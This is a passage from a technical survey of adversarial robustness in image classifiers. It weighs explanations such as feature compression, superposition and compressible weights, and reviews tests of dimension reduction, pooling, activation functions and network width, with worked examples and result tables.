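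The injective network from the previous section shows how small this factor can be. Its score is x₁ + 100x₂, and the two examples are (−3, −0.01) and (3, 0.01). The gradient is (1, 100), so cos θ is about 0.013. Half the distance between the examples is 3, so the smallest change that takes either example to the boundary has length 0.013 × 3, or about 0.04.

Gao and colleagues also tried the calculation on images. They erased part of the top stroke in five MNIST 7s until a convolutional network classified them as 1s. They treated half the distance between the original and the edited image as the change a person would need to see a 1. Successful attacks changed the images by 25% to 82% of this distance. The calculation along the straight path predicted 28% to 80% and came close for four of the five images.

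The ImageNet test used four photographs of springer spaniels and the closest photographs of Afghan hounds. The attack lengths were 6% to 8% of half the distance between the paired photographs, and the predictions ranged from 3% to 8%. All four attacks had lengths between 5.80 and 5.87, so the attack's step size may have determined the result, rather than each image's distance from the boundary. The paired photographs differ in pose and background as well as breed, so half the distance between them probably overstates the largest change even a perfect classifier could withstand.

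### Is compression the root cause?

The conference version of the paper keeps the strong claim in its title, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A short student abstract from the same year has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which fits the evidence better.

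The √d gap is proven only for linear networks with exact outputs on one kind of artificial data. For other networks, the argument nearly restates the problem, because if the gradient has a constant length, a small cos θ and a short attack path describe the same fact. The argument doesn't explain why training produces gradients that are poorly aligned with the difference between classes. In the artificial problem, the exact outputs force this misalignment, but no comparable cause is known for image classifiers.

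Gao and colleagues also argue that compression is necessary for fragility, as long as the gradient's length doesn't change dramatically. A one-dimensional example shows that this isn't true in general. Suppose the two classes have examples at −1 and 1, and the network's score is x − 0.9. There is only one direction, so cos θ is 1 and nothing is compressed. The gradient is constant, and the network classifies both examples correctly. But lowering the example at 1 by slightly more than 0.1 changes its classification, whereas a boundary halfway between the examples would withstand changes up to 1. The argument fails here because it is based on the whole change in score from one example to the other, while an attacker only has to cross the boundary.

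Gao and colleagues leave more general data, architectures and training methods to future work. Their results support the narrower claim that a network can be far less robust than the distance between classes allows if its scores depend on only a small part of that distance.

### Features that share dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of this vulnerability in how a network arranges its features. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a layer represents as a direction. A layer with m outputs has room for only m perpendicular directions. If it represents more than m features, which is called superposition, some of their directions have to overlap.

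Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and its direction is the unit vector vᵢ. Measuring the representation along vⱼ then gives

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i.

The second part is interference. It is usually small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary inputs never contain.

Four classes in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let an input contain four numbers, the evidence for each class, and let the true class be the one with the largest number. A layer assigns the classes the directions right, up, left and down, so its output is

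(x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄).

Each class's score is the length of the output along that class's direction. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1), the output is (0.5, 0.4), and class 1 correctly wins. If an attacker changes the input to (0.57, 0.53, 0.13, 0.07), the output becomes (0.44, 0.46), and class 2 wins. This is a mistake, because class 1 still has the most evidence. The attacker changes all four numbers, including the evidence for classes 3 and 4, whose scores are too low to win.

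The change has a length of 0.06, and anything over 0.05 would have worked. Making class 2 the true winner takes at least 0.071.

### The bottleneck experiments

Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks with a middle layer of m units on this kind of task, using k classes. Because they could recalculate the true class after every attack, they counted an attack as successful only if the prediction changed and the true class didn't.

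In such a network, the best way to raise the score of class t relative to class s is a change proportional to

Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where W is the matrix of the first layer, and wₜ and wₛ are the weights that turn the middle layer's output into the two scores. Attacks found by projected gradient descent pointed almost exactly this way, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. However, the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two scores. An attack that follows gradients should find this direction in any linear network, with or without superposition.

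The stronger evidence comes from varying the number of classes per dimension. This table gives the accuracy under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Having more classes makes the task harder, but that can't explain the whole decline, because the networks kept 87.2% accuracy with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

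In an independent replication with longer training and stronger attacks, accuracy under attack also fell, from 100% to 18.7% in two dimensions and from 97.3% to 30.1% in five. Attacks followed the formula even when every class had its own dimension, but in that case they didn't change the prediction. This confirms that agreement with the formula doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the errors.

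Superposition can also explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. Rotating all the directions in the middle layer together doesn't change the best attack, because their overlaps stay the same. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together in the training data, networks trained from different random weights learned similar arrangements of directions, and 98% of attacks made for one network also worked on another. With unrelated classes, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks worked on another network.

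### Interference or merging?

The middle layer in these experiments also merges inputs. In the four-class example, it maps (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) from class 1 and (0.55, 0.65, 0.05, 0.25) from class 2 to the same output, (0.5, 0.4).

Overlapping directions are not harmful on their own. A layer can fit the evidence for three classes into two dimensions by giving the classes directions 120° apart. Every pair of directions overlaps, but the difference between any two scores is 1.5 times the difference in evidence, so the class with the most evidence always gets the highest score. The layer merges only inputs whose evidence differs by the same amount for all three classes, and these inputs have the same true class.

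Choosing the largest of k numbers requires only the k − 1 independent differences between them. A layer with k − 1 dimensions can keep all of these differences, but a layer with fewer must merge some inputs from different classes. Every network in the table with two or more classes per dimension must do this merging, so the experiments increase interference and harmful merging together. They show that representing many classes in few dimensions makes a network vulnerable, but they don't show that interference alone does.

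### Superposition in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, image classifiers built from attention layers, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a linear bottleneck of m units just before the ten class scores.

They then checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered it for "horse". The last column below gives the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects, excluding the original and target classes. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 2/255.

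| Bottleneck units | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

A narrower bottleneck made the side effects much more predictable. This is partly expected, because a representation of two numbers can only move within a plane, which leaves the attacker few options. The same trend appeared in ResNet-50 and in MLP-Mixer, an image model without convolutions or attention.

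But widening the bottleneck hardly made the network more robust. With ten units, each class could have its own dimension, yet accuracy under attack was only 2.3 percentage points higher than with two, and the wide network kept a smaller share of its correct answers (15%, compared with 20% for the narrow one). Superposition at the last layer therefore affects what an attack looks like, but these networks must have other weaknesses that are just as easy to exploit. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input.

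Interference can also appear without an inserted bottleneck. Weight decay is a common training method that keeps pulling all weights towards zero. Stevinson and colleagues increased it in a transformer whose representation has 384 numbers, and measured the effective dimension by counting how many perpendicular directions account for 95% of the variance between images:

| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation |
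|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

The side effects again became more predictable as the dimension fell. Ten classes can be equally far apart in nine dimensions but not in eight, so below nine some classes have to be closer together than others. However, the correlation doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed. An effective dimension of 6 also doesn't mean that the layers merge all inputs that differ only in the other directions. Those directions hold 5% of the variance between ordinary images, and attacked images may vary more along them.

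### A few sensitive directions

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, which shares two authors with the superposition paper, studies the weights instead of the features. It calls a list of numbers compressible if a few of them make up most of the total. In the list 10, 1, 1, 1, for example, the 10 makes up 77% of the sum, so dropping the other three numbers loses only 23%.

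The paper applies this to the singular values and the rows of each weight matrix. If a few singular values dominate, the matrix is close to a low-rank matrix. If a few rows dominate, most units contribute little, and removing them makes the network smaller and faster.

Concentrating the weights this way makes a layer more sensitive in some directions. Suppose a matrix has 400 singular values and a fixed Frobenius norm F, the square root of the sum of their squares. If all the singular values are equal, each is F/20, but if only four are non-zero and those four are equal, each is F/2. The layer then stretches changes along four directions ten times as much as it did when all 400 were equal.

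The paper turns this into a bound on the largest singular value, σ₁. Let h be the number of singular values, k the number of dominant ones and r the share of the total that the others make up. Let β measure how unequal the dominant values are, so that the smallest of them is (1 − β)σ₁. The k dominant values add up to at least k(1 − β)σ₁. They also add up to (1 − r) times the total, and the total is at most √h × F. Therefore

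σ₁ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − β) × (√h/k) × F.

For fixed r and β, the bound rises as fewer values dominate. It can be very loose. In the example with four equal values, it allows σ₁ to be as large as 5F, but σ₁ is actually F/2 and can never exceed F.

To cover a whole network, the paper multiplies the bounds for the layers and corrects for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. The result, L, limits how much the layers before the final score can stretch any change. For two classes, the logistic loss grows by at most 1 for every unit by which the score moves in the wrong direction. An attacker with budget ε can move the score by at most εL times the length of the final weight vector c, so

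robust loss ≤ ordinary loss + ε × L × ‖c‖.

This is an upper bound on the robust loss of one network, whereas the collision bound is a lower bound for every classifier that uses a given representation. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the loss is higher, so the case that compressible networks are more vulnerable depends mainly on experiments.

### Tests of compressible networks

In a network with two hidden layers, the bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured gap between robust and ordinary loss. The two rose together, but the bound may still have been far from the true gap. The experiment varied compressibility by restricting the rank of the weight matrices. A lower rank means a larger null space, so some of the increase in the gap may have come from merging.

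A test on MNIST, using a network with 400 hidden units, comes closer to isolating sensitivity. It penalized the sum of the singular values while keeping the Frobenius norm fixed. This mostly shrinks the smaller singular values, which doesn't affect collision distances unless one of those values reaches zero. As the penalty increased, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions and moved the representation further relative to its length, as the explanation predicts.

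*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* reports the same pattern in much larger models. Training that encouraged a few dominant rows made ResNet-18 and a vision transformer easier to attack on CIFAR-10, and it did the same to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after only a round of fine-tuning on captioned photographs. Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but the more compressible ones were still easier to attack. The weakness also persisted when the researchers froze a ResNet-18 trained on one set of images and trained a new final layer for another set.

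If a few directions are sensitive for all inputs, a single perturbation should be able to fool the network on many images. Networks with a few dominant rows were more vulnerable to these universal perturbations. Networks with larger weights overall were easier to fool with perturbations made for each image, but not with universal ones. This is good evidence that the sensitive directions depend on the network rather than on particular images.

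Some earlier studies of compression found that sparse networks were more robust, while others found that the effect depended on the kind and amount of sparsity. Compression can make the weights smaller overall or remove directions that an attacker could otherwise use. According to the paper, these effects may offset some of the harm.

### How these weaknesses differ from merging

In all three accounts, an attacker has to cover only the part of the distance between two classes that affects the network's scores. The accounts differ on which property of the network matters. Gao and colleagues emphasize the angle of the gradient rather than its length. The compressibility bound depends on how far a layer can stretch a change, and the superposition account depends on how the class directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues point out that rank alone doesn't determine an attack, because two networks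 of equal rank can arrange their classes differently within the same dimensions.

The network with the score x₁ + 100x₂ shows that these ideas are distinct. It merges no inputs, and it has no superposition because its two features have perpendicular directions. But one singular value of its first layer is 100 times the other, and its gradient is almost perpendicular to the difference between the two examples.

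This network would become robust if only its final step were changed to use x₁ alone as the score, even though its first layer would be just as compressible. A sensitive direction makes a network vulnerable only if later layers use it. However, changing the final step can't fix the layer that maps four classes into two dimensions, because that layer has already merged inputs from classes 1 and 2.

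## Which design choices have changed robustness in tests?

The lower bound on robust loss describes the best possible classifier, and trained networks often do much worse. A design change can therefore make a trained network more robust even if it merges more inputs and raises the bound. A change that removes merging may not improve robustness if the network fails for another reason. Researchers have tested changes to input size, stride and pooling, activation function, and width.

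### Why fewer input dimensions can help

A step that reduces the dimension of the input can't improve the best achievable robustness.

Such a step can still help, as the network with the score x₁ + 100x₂ shows. A change of about 0.04 fools it because it gives x₂ so much weight, although its two examples collide only at a budget of just over 3. Deleting x₂ before the first layer lowers that budget to exactly 3, so the best achievable robustness drops very slightly. But the score is now x₁ alone, and an attacker needs a change of 3 to fool the network.

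Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to choose which directions to keep. It finds the perpendicular directions in which the training images vary most and describes each image by its position along the first K of them. *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2016) reports that the first 100 components preserve over 90% of the variance on MNIST. They therefore keep about 95% of the typical distance between two images, whereas a random projection to 100 dimensions keeps 36%. PCA should therefore shorten most collision distances much less than a random layer of the same width.

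In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that the last 74 principal components of MNIST contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, because pixels near the border are nearly always black. A network often keeps its random starting weights for those pixels, and an attacker can exploit those weights.

### Non-invertible transformations

Wang and colleagues tested two dimension-reducing steps, each placed in front of an MNIST classifier to stop attackers from following the gradient back to the pixels. The first is linear and turns an image into 100 numbers, some from PCA and the rest from a matrix with highly correlated columns, then adds random noise. The second is a convolutional network with 30 outputs, trained to place images of the same digit close together and images of different digits at least a fixed distance apart.

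An ordinary network misclassified 89.8% of the attacked images. With the linear step, the error rate fell to between 26% and 36%, except when PCA supplied only 5 of the 100 numbers. With the learned step, it fell to 13.8%, though this test used only five of the ten digits.

However, Wang and colleagues created the attacked images using other networks, which can make the error rate much lower. In their tests, an adversarially trained network misclassified 78.1% of the images designed to fool it, but 25.1% of those designed to fool an ordinary network.

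Their own defence relied on the transformation being hard to invert, but an attacker can calculate gradients without inverting it. If the linear step turns x into Cx, the gradient with respect to the pixels is Cᵀ times the gradient with respect to the 100 outputs, which is easy to calculate. The learned step is itself a network, so backpropagation works there too. The merging that makes the linear step non-invertible also gives an attacker more options.

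### A direct attack on PCA

Carlini and Wagner used attacks designed with full knowledge of the network to test a similar defence, which Bhagoji and colleagues had proposed. They trained 26 fully connected networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, and varied the number of principal components from 9 to 784. For each network, they measured the average ℓ2 length of the change needed to make it assign an image to a chosen wrong class.

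The most robust network used 25 components. The changes needed to fool it were nearly three times as large as those needed to fool the network that kept all 784. If networks came close to the bound, we would expect the 25-component network to be less robust, because discarding the other 759 components can only shorten collision distances.

But the network with 25 components was still less robust and less accurate than almost any undefended convolutional network. Carlini and Wagner then used PCA to project each image onto its first K components, turned the result back into an image and trained a convolutional network on that. It was no more robust than a convolutional network trained without the projection.

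The projection merges the same images whichever network follows it, so merging can't explain why only the fully connected network gained. That network probably gained because it has separate weights for every pixel, including border pixels that are always black in training. A convolutional network uses the same filters across the whole picture, so it learns their weights from the strokes in the middle. PCA would then fix a weakness that the convolutional network doesn't have.

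The repair may also be specific to MNIST. Attacked MNIST images differed from ordinary ones mainly in the last components, but Carlini and Wagner found no such detectable difference on CIFAR-10.

### Random projections

Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi (2021), in *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness*, combined several classifiers that each take a different random projection of the image as input. On MNIST, they used 6 to 15 projections with 8 to 20 dimensions each, and added the classifiers' probabilities to those of an ordinary network. Under projected gradient descent attacks with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, the ordinary network alone was 0.7% accurate, while the combined classifiers were 50% to 60% accurate.

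This test also used images designed to fool the ordinary network. Smaller projections did better against those images. With 15 projections, accuracy was 60.3% for 8 dimensions and 55.6% for 20.

Larger projections should be harder to attack through collisions. A random projection from 784 dimensions to 8 keeps about 10% of the distance between two images, so images that are 6 apart can be made to collide with an ℓ2 budget of about 0.3. Making them collide in all 15 projections at once takes about 1.2, which is still far below 8.4, the largest ℓ2 length that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows. An attacker who knew the projections could therefore make them nearly useless as a defence, and would then only have to fool the ordinary network as well. The reported gain shows that attacks transfer poorly to the projected classifiers, but it doesn't show that those classifiers are robust.

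The defence also reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 76.5% to between 62% and 68%.

### Low-rank representations

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, reduced the dimension of a hidden representation instead of the input. During training, a side branch multiplies each representation a by a matrix W of limited rank, after adding a vector b. The loss then includes the penalty

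‖Wᵀ(a + b) − (a + b)‖²,

which is small only if the representations lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A second penalty keeps their length near 1, since the network could otherwise satisfy the first by shrinking everything towards zero. The finished network doesn't use the side branch, so the branch itself merges nothing.

They trained the networks only on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked them in 20 steps. "Copied attack" below means an attack using images designed to fool an ordinary network with the same architecture.

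| Network | Budget per pixel value | Accuracy under direct attack | Accuracy under copied attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 8/255 | 31.0% | |
| ResNet-50, low-rank | 8/255 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-50, low-rank | 20/255 | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 8/255 | 26.7% | |
| ResNet-18, low-rank at two layers | 8/255 | 37.6% | 62.5% |

Results from the copied attacks contradict the very large apparent gain for ResNet-50. A direct attacker could also use the copied images, so a thorough direct attack must succeed at least as often. At a budget of 20/255, at least 79% of the images have a perturbation that fools the low-rank ResNet-50, but the direct attack failed to find one for most of these images. This suggests gradient masking, where following the gradients no longer leads to perturbations that exist. The ordinary network's 31.0% accuracy also suggests that the attack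 was weak, since the standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined had 0% accuracy at 8/255.

The ResNet-18 result is more believable because there the direct attack was stronger than the copied one. But the gain is only about 11 percentage points, and a stronger attack might shrink it.

Sanyal and colleagues also inserted an explicit linear bottleneck at the same position with the same rank limit. The resulting network was no more robust than the ordinary one and sometimes less. They attribute this to early training, when a random bottleneck can cancel gradient directions that the earlier layers need for learning. Another possible explanation is merging, since the bottleneck discards the same directions for every input, while the penalty only encourages clean images to stay near a subspace, so attacked images may leave it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the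 two explanations.

### Larger images

Under the merging account, if the first layer has a fixed width, an attacker should need a smaller change per pixel on larger images. Suppose we double the height and width of every image by repeating pixels. The number of pixels n quadruples, and the ℓ2 distance between any two images doubles. The share of that distance kept by a randomly oriented layer with m outputs, √(m/n), halves. The collision distance therefore stays the same in ℓ2, but the attacker can spread the change over four times as many pixels, so the typical change per pixel halves.

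Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, arrived at the same scaling without using merging. Consider a single unit that adds up d inputs with random weights. Networks usually start with weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the output on a similar scale whatever d is. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight changes the output by about

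d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d.

The output thus becomes more sensitive to a fixed change per pixel as the image grows. Its sensitivity to a change of fixed ℓ2 size stays constant, while the ℓ2 distances between images grow.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that untrained networks of nearly all common architectures follow this rule, almost regardless of how their layers connect. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened and eventually vanished under a strong penalty on the gradients. Fixed-width merging and random weights would both produce the same scaling, so we can't tell which is responsible just by observing it in a test.

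In a larger test, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*) shrank high-resolution photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the content stayed the same, and trained 192 networks. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 from the smallest images to the largest.

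Measured per pixel, larger images are clearly easier to attack. In ℓ2, the picture is less uniform. Multiplying the mean squared change by the number of values in the image and taking the square root gives these lengths for ResNet-50:

| Task | Training | ℓ2 change at 64 pixels | ℓ2 change at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kinds of food | Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 30 kinds of food | Adversarial | 1.97 | 5.22 |
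| 10 image generators | Ordinary | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 10 image generators | Adversarial | 0.80 | 0.32 |

On the food photographs, the required ℓ2 change more than doubled. When the task was to identify which AI system generated a picture, it fell by about half or more. The simple scaling predicts that it would stay constant on both tasks. But enlarging the images by repeating pixels would put them about six times as far apart, so even on the food photographs, an attacker has to cover a smaller share of the distance between images at the larger size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size matters more when a classifier relies on weak cues, as it probably must to identify an image generator.

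Under some theorems, adversarial examples become unavoidable in high dimensions if each class spreads smoothly over the space of all images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes aren't spread this way. They estimated the volume of a box around each class, and this volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. The theorems' bounds are therefore uninformative for these images. This leaves open whether the remaining effect of image size comes from the data or from the networks.

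One of the four architectures uses the image encoder from CLIP, which first resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels. Pictures with a side of 128 pixels are enlarged and keep all their information, while those with a side of 256 shrink and lose some, so different pictures can be merged. If this merging mattered much, we would expect an unusually large drop in robustness between the two sizes. On the food photographs with ordinary training, the mean squared change needed fell by a factor of 1.8 for CLIP and by 2.3 to 3.8 for the other three architectures. The architectures differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the resizing did much harm.

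### Stride and average pooling

Many convolutional networks end by averaging each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, recommends enlarging the grid of positions before this step, either by using a larger input image or by reducing the stride of earlier layers. For example, if one layer of a CIFAR-10 network moves its filters by one pixel instead of two, the final grid can grow from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8.

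If merging limits robustness, reducing a layer's stride from 2 to 1 should help at most slightly. With the same filters, a stride of 1 produces all the outputs of a stride of 2 plus others, so it can't merge more inputs at that layer. But the network later averages each channel over the whole grid, which leaves 512 outputs in a ResNet-18 regardless of the grid's size.

Enlarging the image doesn't add information either. Xu and colleagues give the example of an input with two numbers, p and q. Enlarging it threefold gives p, p, p, q, q, q, and a filter that covers two neighbours then produces five outputs. The first two are always equal, and so are the last two. However many outputs the layer has, they all depend only on p and q.

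Xu and colleagues base their argument on sensitivity instead. Suppose random noise changes the values on a grid of H × W positions independently, with an average change of zero and each change between a and b. The probability that the average over the grid moves by γ or more is then at most

2 exp(−2HWγ² / (b − a)²).

If each value changes by at most 0.5 in either direction and γ is 0.2, this limit is 56% for a 4 × 4 grid and 1.2% for an 8 × 8 grid. The larger grid helps because positive and negative changes cancel out.

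Random changes don't cancel out under max pooling, which keeps only the largest value. The more of these changes there are, the larger the largest one tends to be. For max pooling over the whole grid, the corresponding upper limit on the change in the output is therefore about 18% higher for an 8 × 8 grid than for a 4 × 4 grid. In a test with random noise and an untrained network, Xu and colleagues found that the actual change also rose with grid size after max pooling, but fell after average pooling. The higher limit alone doesn't prove that max pooling is less stable on a larger grid, because a limit can rise without the actual change rising.

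Unlike random noise, an attack can raise every position by 0.2, which raises the average by 0.2 whatever the size of the grid. The calculation therefore can't show that larger grids resist attacks, so the case for them depends on the experiments.

Xu and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 and a variant of ResNet-18, and combined the changes with several forms of adversarial training. They report higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The narrowest layer before the class scores didn't get wider, so the gain can't come from less merging there. Since clean accuracy also rose, part of the gain probably comes from the network's greater capacity to fit complex patterns. Xu and colleagues also warn that grids can become too large, because the individual changes may grow with the grid.

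This result need not conflict with the finding that larger images are easier to attack, because a higher-resolution photograph gives the attacker more pixels to change, while enlarging an image inside the network does not.

### Average pooling or max pooling?

Collision distances don't consistently favour one kind of pooling. These are the distances for pairs of 2 × 2 blocks, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

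| Pair of blocks | No pooling | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One white pixel and all black | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All white and all black | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| One white pixel in different corners | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

For the first pair, average pooling lets the attacker spread the change over all four pixels. For the second pair, max pooling lets the attacker brighten a single pixel of the black block instead of all four.

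Networks have been more robust in tests with average pooling than with max pooling. *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) replaced max pooling with average pooling in an MNIST network, retrained the network adversarially and found it more robust. Networks for CIFAR-10 also became more robust. With max pooling, attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 changed which position held the largest value in 40.9% of cases at the first pooling layer and 18.1% at the second. The paper concludes that attacks make max pooling drop features that the network needs.

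That loses information but isn't necessarily a collision, because the attacked image may still have a different representation from every image of another class. The same budget also allows large changes to MNIST images, so many switches are unsurprising.

*The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) compared max pooling with a strided convolution followed by a ReLU. On CIFAR-10, networks that used the convolution were less accurate under attack, especially at larger budgets. One version used a 1 × 1 filter. If such a filter moves two pixels at a time, it skips three of every four positions, so an attacker can change those without affecting the layer's output. This fits the merging account, but networks with 3 × 3 filters, which cover every position, were also less robust than those with max pooling.

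The comparison used a single-step attack, which relies on the gradient at the starting image and may miss weaknesses further away. It is therefore weaker evidence for max pooling than the same result against a stronger attack would be.

### Activation functions

If the way ReLUs merge inputs were a major cause of vulnerability, networks with an injective activation such as leaky ReLU should be noticeably more robust than ReLU networks trained the same way.

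Changing the activation also changes the gradients. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient can change abruptly during an attack. Adversarial training uses gradients to create its attacks, and a smoother activation may give it better examples to learn from. Four common activations separate this effect from merging:

| Activation | Output for t | Inputs it merges | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
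| ReLU | max(0, t) | All negative numbers | Jumps at 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | t, or 0.01t if t is negative | None | Jumps at 0 |
| SiLU | t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) | At most two at a time | Smooth |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eᵗ) | None | Smooth |

Under the same adversarial training, leaky ReLU and softplus should be most robust if merging matters most, whereas SiLU and softplus should be if smooth gradients matter most.

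The available evidence concerns PSSiLU, a smooth activation that can merge inputs. According to Xu and colleagues, Dai and colleagues developed it as a version of SiLU with trainable parameters, and it significantly increased robustness when extra training images were available. Extra images don't change which inputs an activation merges, so the need for them suggests that PSSiLU helps by improving learning rather than by preserving information.

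The random convolutional networks that Daniely and Mehalel studied are fragile even though their activations are smooth, so avoiding the ReLU isn't enough to make a network robust.

### Width

If merging limits robustness, extra width should help narrow layers and do little for layers that are already wide, such as most convolutional layers. The 2023 experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues support the prediction for narrow layers, but they measured the bound rather than the networks' accuracy.

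Xu and colleagues note that most of the best results for adversarial robustness come from large networks, and attribute this to their capacity. They add that wider and deeper networks are likely to be more sensitive to small changes, which counteracts the benefit of greater capacity.

The conflict is clearest in a network's last stage. Earlier work cited by Xu and colleagues found that WideResNet, a residual network with many channels, became more robust when its last stage had fewer layers and channels. In a common version for CIFAR-10, this stage outputs 640 channels, each then averaged to a single number. Halving the channels would leave 320 numbers, which could preserve fewer differences between images. If merging in this stage were limiting robustness, shrinking the stage should have made the network less robust. The improvement more likely came from reduced sensitivity, but the network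 also lost layers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of width.

The measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show how strongly training affects a comparison of architectures. These are the ℓ2 lengths for the food photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, converted as before:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder with a small classifier | 0.22 | 0.28 |
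| EfficientNet | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| MobileNet | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.41 | 1.97 |

With ordinary training, the three convolutional networks are almost equally easy to fool. Adversarial training makes ResNet-50 nearly three times as robust as the other two. The number of weights alone doesn't explain this, because the EfficientNet model has almost as many as ResNet-50 and MobileNet has far fewer. The CLIP network gains the least, probably because its encoder stays frozen and only the small classifier on top can adapt.
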